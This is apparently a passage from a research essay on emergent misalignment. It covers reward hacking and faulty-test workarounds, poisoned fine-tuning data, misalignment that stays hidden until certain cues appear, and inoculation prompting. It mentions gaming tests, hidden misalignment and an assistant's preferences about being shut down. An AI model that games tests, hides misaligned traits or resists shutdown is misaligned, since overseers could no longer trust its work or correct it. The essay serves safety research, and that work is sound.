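The reasoning probably explains this. The model mentions the tests in half of the 146 examples, states an intention to pass them in 32%, and points out that one is wrong in 20%. In one example, it considers adding a condition to get around a faulty test, then decides to write the correct logic first. The program it writes is fine, but a model trained on this example also learns to think about the workaround.

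The fine-tuning formula shows why a filter on programs can't prevent this. If r is the reasoning and a is the final program, the loss for one example is:

−log p(r, a | x) = −log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

The filter guarantees that a is honest, so it affects only what the model learns from the last term. The first term raises the probability of the reasoning, which nobody filtered. A model whose objective was just to write correct programs would have given a low probability to a plan to pass every test by any means, so it would have scored worse on the examples that contain such a plan. The data as a whole were therefore slightly misspecified, even though the labels were perfect for the programs.

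GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples itself, so they may also contain hidden signals like those in the number lists that passed on a love of owls. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it.

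The researchers distinguish their result from goal misgeneralization because the training data are not underspecified relative to the test data, so the model faces no new situation that it could misjudge. A commenter added that goal misgeneralization usually means earning reward for the wrong reason, whereas this model had learned a reflex that did not help it earn reward.

Intention also complicates this case. The researchers set out to produce a reward hacker, so the training succeeded by their standard. It would count as a failure only for a hypothetical developer who cleaned a dataset and expected an honest model.

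The researchers tried only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of the explanation. They also say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

### The verdicts side by side

The table adds the insecure-code and risk-choice models. It uses a reasonable developer's standard for cases where nobody recorded an intention but hardly any developer would defend the behavior.

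| Case | Intention for new situations | Do the examples imply what spread? | Did a goal spread? | Could the model still behave as intended? | Goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues? | Under Langosco and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (GPT-4o) | Ordinary answers, by a reasonable standard | Weakly | Probably not | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| Risky choices | None recorded | A liking for risk, yes; a taste for conspiracy media, no | Unclear outside the quiz | Probably | No verdict without an intention | No verdict; a rule explains the choices equally well |
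| Archaic bird names | Present-day answers, by a reasonable standard | Old names, yes; an old speaker, doubtful | More likely a role or a false belief | Probably | Only if the model nearly always keeps up the role | Unsettled |
| Reward hacking in realistic training | Honest work | Cheating, yes; other misbehavior, less so | Perhaps the pursuit of a high score | Probably | No, because the reward was wrong | No for the hacks; possible for the rest |
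| Claims of consciousness | None recorded | In part | Little sign of one | Yes | No verdict without an intention | No verdict; no goal shown |
| Correct answers, suspicious reasoning | Hacks for the researchers; honest code for most developers | The reasoning does, the programs don't | More likely a habit | Probably | No, because the situation isn't new | No, for the same reason |

No row contains a plain yes, partly because of how the cases were chosen. Researchers publish their most surprising results, and these often come from experiments with no intended outcome. The hypothetical museum and the companion-app company would have stronger grounds than the actual researchers for claiming goal misgeneralization. The goal column would still be hard to satisfy, because most of these studies looked for a change in character and used short questions that can't show much persistence.

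### Changing the data

If these labels are useful, they should help a developer choose a remedy. When the feedback is correct but incomplete, the developer should add examples that separate the intended goal from the alternatives, or limit how far the training can change other behavior. The developer should correct wrong feedback or change its context.

The museum needs the first kind of remedy. It could add ordinary conversations with present-day answers, just as a few randomly placed coins helped the CoinRun agent. It could also penalize changes in the model's behavior on subjects other than birds, which is how researchers kept training on bad medical advice from causing general misalignment.

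Adding variety would help much less for a coding model trained with a faulty grader. If the grader rewards hacks on every kind of problem, a wider range of problems will teach the model to hack more widely. The remedy is to fix the grader or stop rewarding the hacks.

The share of bad examples needed to misalign a model can depend on the subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each mixing good and bad examples from the same subject. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples (4,500) were insecure, while for health advice it was enough for 25% (1,500) to contain subtle errors.

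These figures are not safety limits. The researchers say that 25% is not a lower bound, and that other work on poisoned data has changed models' behavior with much smaller shares. In the earlier medical-advice experiment, a sixth was enough. The gap between code and health may also reflect how the data was made rather than the subject. All the advice datasets caused more misalignment than the code, which the researchers attribute to the way they generated the advice.

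A model can also change before the tests detect anything. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. A developer who cuts the share of bad examples from 75% to 20% might therefore get a clean test result from a model that has moved some way towards misalignment.

### How inoculation prompting works

When a developer can't remove the bad examples, perhaps because those examples also teach something useful, inoculation prompting is an option. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the requests, leaves the replies unchanged, fine-tunes on the modified examples, and then uses the model without the instruction.

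Tan and colleagues showed this with a harmless example. They rewrote the answers to some math questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, and the model learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

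It also works when only some of the examples have the unwanted trait. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. With the instruction added to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. In a simplified case, the model chooses only between Spanish and English, and a single internal number z determines the probability of Spanish, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). For a Spanish training example, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to z is −(1 − p). If p is 0.01 without the instruction, training pushes z upward with a strength of 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.95, the strength falls to 0.05.

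Researchers tested this idea by first teaching a small Qwen model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, but only because the model had learned what to expect from Bob. The result was less consistent for Alice, a character they had associated with capital letters.

For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It substantially reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, though such answers still occurred very rarely. The models also kept the narrow behavior they were trained on, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the instruction. This is ideal for a company that wants flawed code for security exercises. A company that hadn't checked its data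 would still have an assistant that writes insecure code, though it would rarely give misaligned answers.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same idea and took the name "inoculation prompting" at Daniel Tan's suggestion. They aimed the instruction at the narrow habit itself. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model only on programs that pass the visible test but fail on other inputs. Training with an instruction that asked for such programs made the model hack less and write more correct programs than ordinary training did. Two of the four instructions they tried made it better than it had been before fine-tuning. They think the model could still learn proper code and how to follow instructions from the hacks without learning to hack.

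In inoculation, the request accounts for the bad behavior, so the model has less to learn from it. The perfect-labels experiment reversed this process: the researchers generated the examples with an instruction to hack and removed it before training, so the model learned from reasoning about hacks that nothing in the request accounted for.

Putting the explanation in the training request itself seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents to make it believe that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model professed this belief even under adversarial questioning and in debate, but the documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts, by contrast, reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to hack.

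Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by testing candidates on the model before fine-tuning and picking the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behavior. In four comparisons, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behavior and how well it later protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed with the Qwen model, which did not follow any of the instructions before training. Small changes in wording can also matter. In one of their experiments, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence starting with "Respond".

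The method has more serious limits. The developer has to know in advance which behavior to name, and anyone surprised by emergent misalignment could not have done so. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave on request. Both papers studied only supervised fine-tuning, although *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that the method can also work when a model learns to hack during training.

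An inoculated model may also still have the trait. Tan and colleagues could fairly easily bring back misaligned answers with certain system prompts, including one that only mentioned the kind of code the model writes. Dubiński and colleagues warn that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until certain cues appear in the context. A developer who tests the model only with neutral questions could miss this misalignment.

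### Do the remedies depend on the verdict?

One could object that choosing a remedy doesn't require deciding whether the model misgeneralized its goal or learned exactly what the data taught. If inoculation reduces an unwanted behavior, a developer can use it in either case.

Wichers and colleagues' four experiments are a good test of this objection. The paper describes all four datasets as misspecified, but two were closer to underspecified, because a model with the intended aim would have done about as well in training as one with the unwanted habit.

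| Task | Training examples | Would a model with the intended aim have scored about as well? | Effect of a suitable inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Every program passes only the visible test | No | Fewer hacks and more correct programs |
| Replying to posts on Reddit | The replies are persuasive but abusive | No | Less abuse with four of five prompts |
| Rating restaurant reviews | The ratings are correct, but every review that mentions ambiance is favorable and the others aren't | Yes | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
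| Checking a user's arithmetic | The user is always right, and the assistant agrees and gives praise | Yes, apart from the praise | Most prompts that presented the user as right made the model less likely to accept wrong answers |

The arithmetic task is close to a textbook case of goal misgeneralization. "Agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user" fit the examples equally well, but they lead to different answers when the user makes a mistake. Inoculation helped on this task and with the abusive replies, where the feedback was plainly wrong, so the objection is largely correct about inoculation.

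It's less convincing about the other remedies, because several of them work only for one kind of fault. Checking each example against the intended aim can find insecure code or a rewarded hack, but it would miss the problem with the restaurant ratings, because each rating is correct. That problem is a pattern across the dataset, which can be fixed by adding favorable reviews that don't mention ambiance and unfavorable ones that do.

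A limit on spread has the opposite weakness, since the penalized medical model still gave bad medical advice. That's a success if the developer wanted a model that gives bad advice only about medicine, perhaps for research. If the bad advice was in the data by mistake, the penalty has limited its spread to other topics but hasn't corrected the medical advice.

Sometimes it is better to start with a remedy other than changing the data or adding a limit. Reducing the learning rate made GPT-4o much less misaligned, and it is easy to try and requires no judgment about what the examples imply. In the companion app, the unwanted preferences seem to follow from the claim of consciousness itself. The company could add examples in which the assistant has feelings and doesn't mind being shut down, but it might do better to reconsider whether the app should claim to be conscious at all.

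In all these choices, the steps behind the verdict are useful rather than the final label. A developer needs to know whether any examples contradict the intended aim, and whether the unwanted behavior follows from what the examples teach. Whether the thing that spread is strictly a goal makes little difference to which remedy to try first. It matters more for the tests afterwards, because a system with a goal may find another way to pursue it once the developer has blocked the first.

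A developer who can't settle these questions could reasonably try inoculation first. Wichers and colleagues also applied it to data with no bad behavior to suppress and found no significant loss of task performance, although one model became worse at following instructions. The developer should then test the model with neutral requests, the inoculation prompt, and requests that resemble the training examples.
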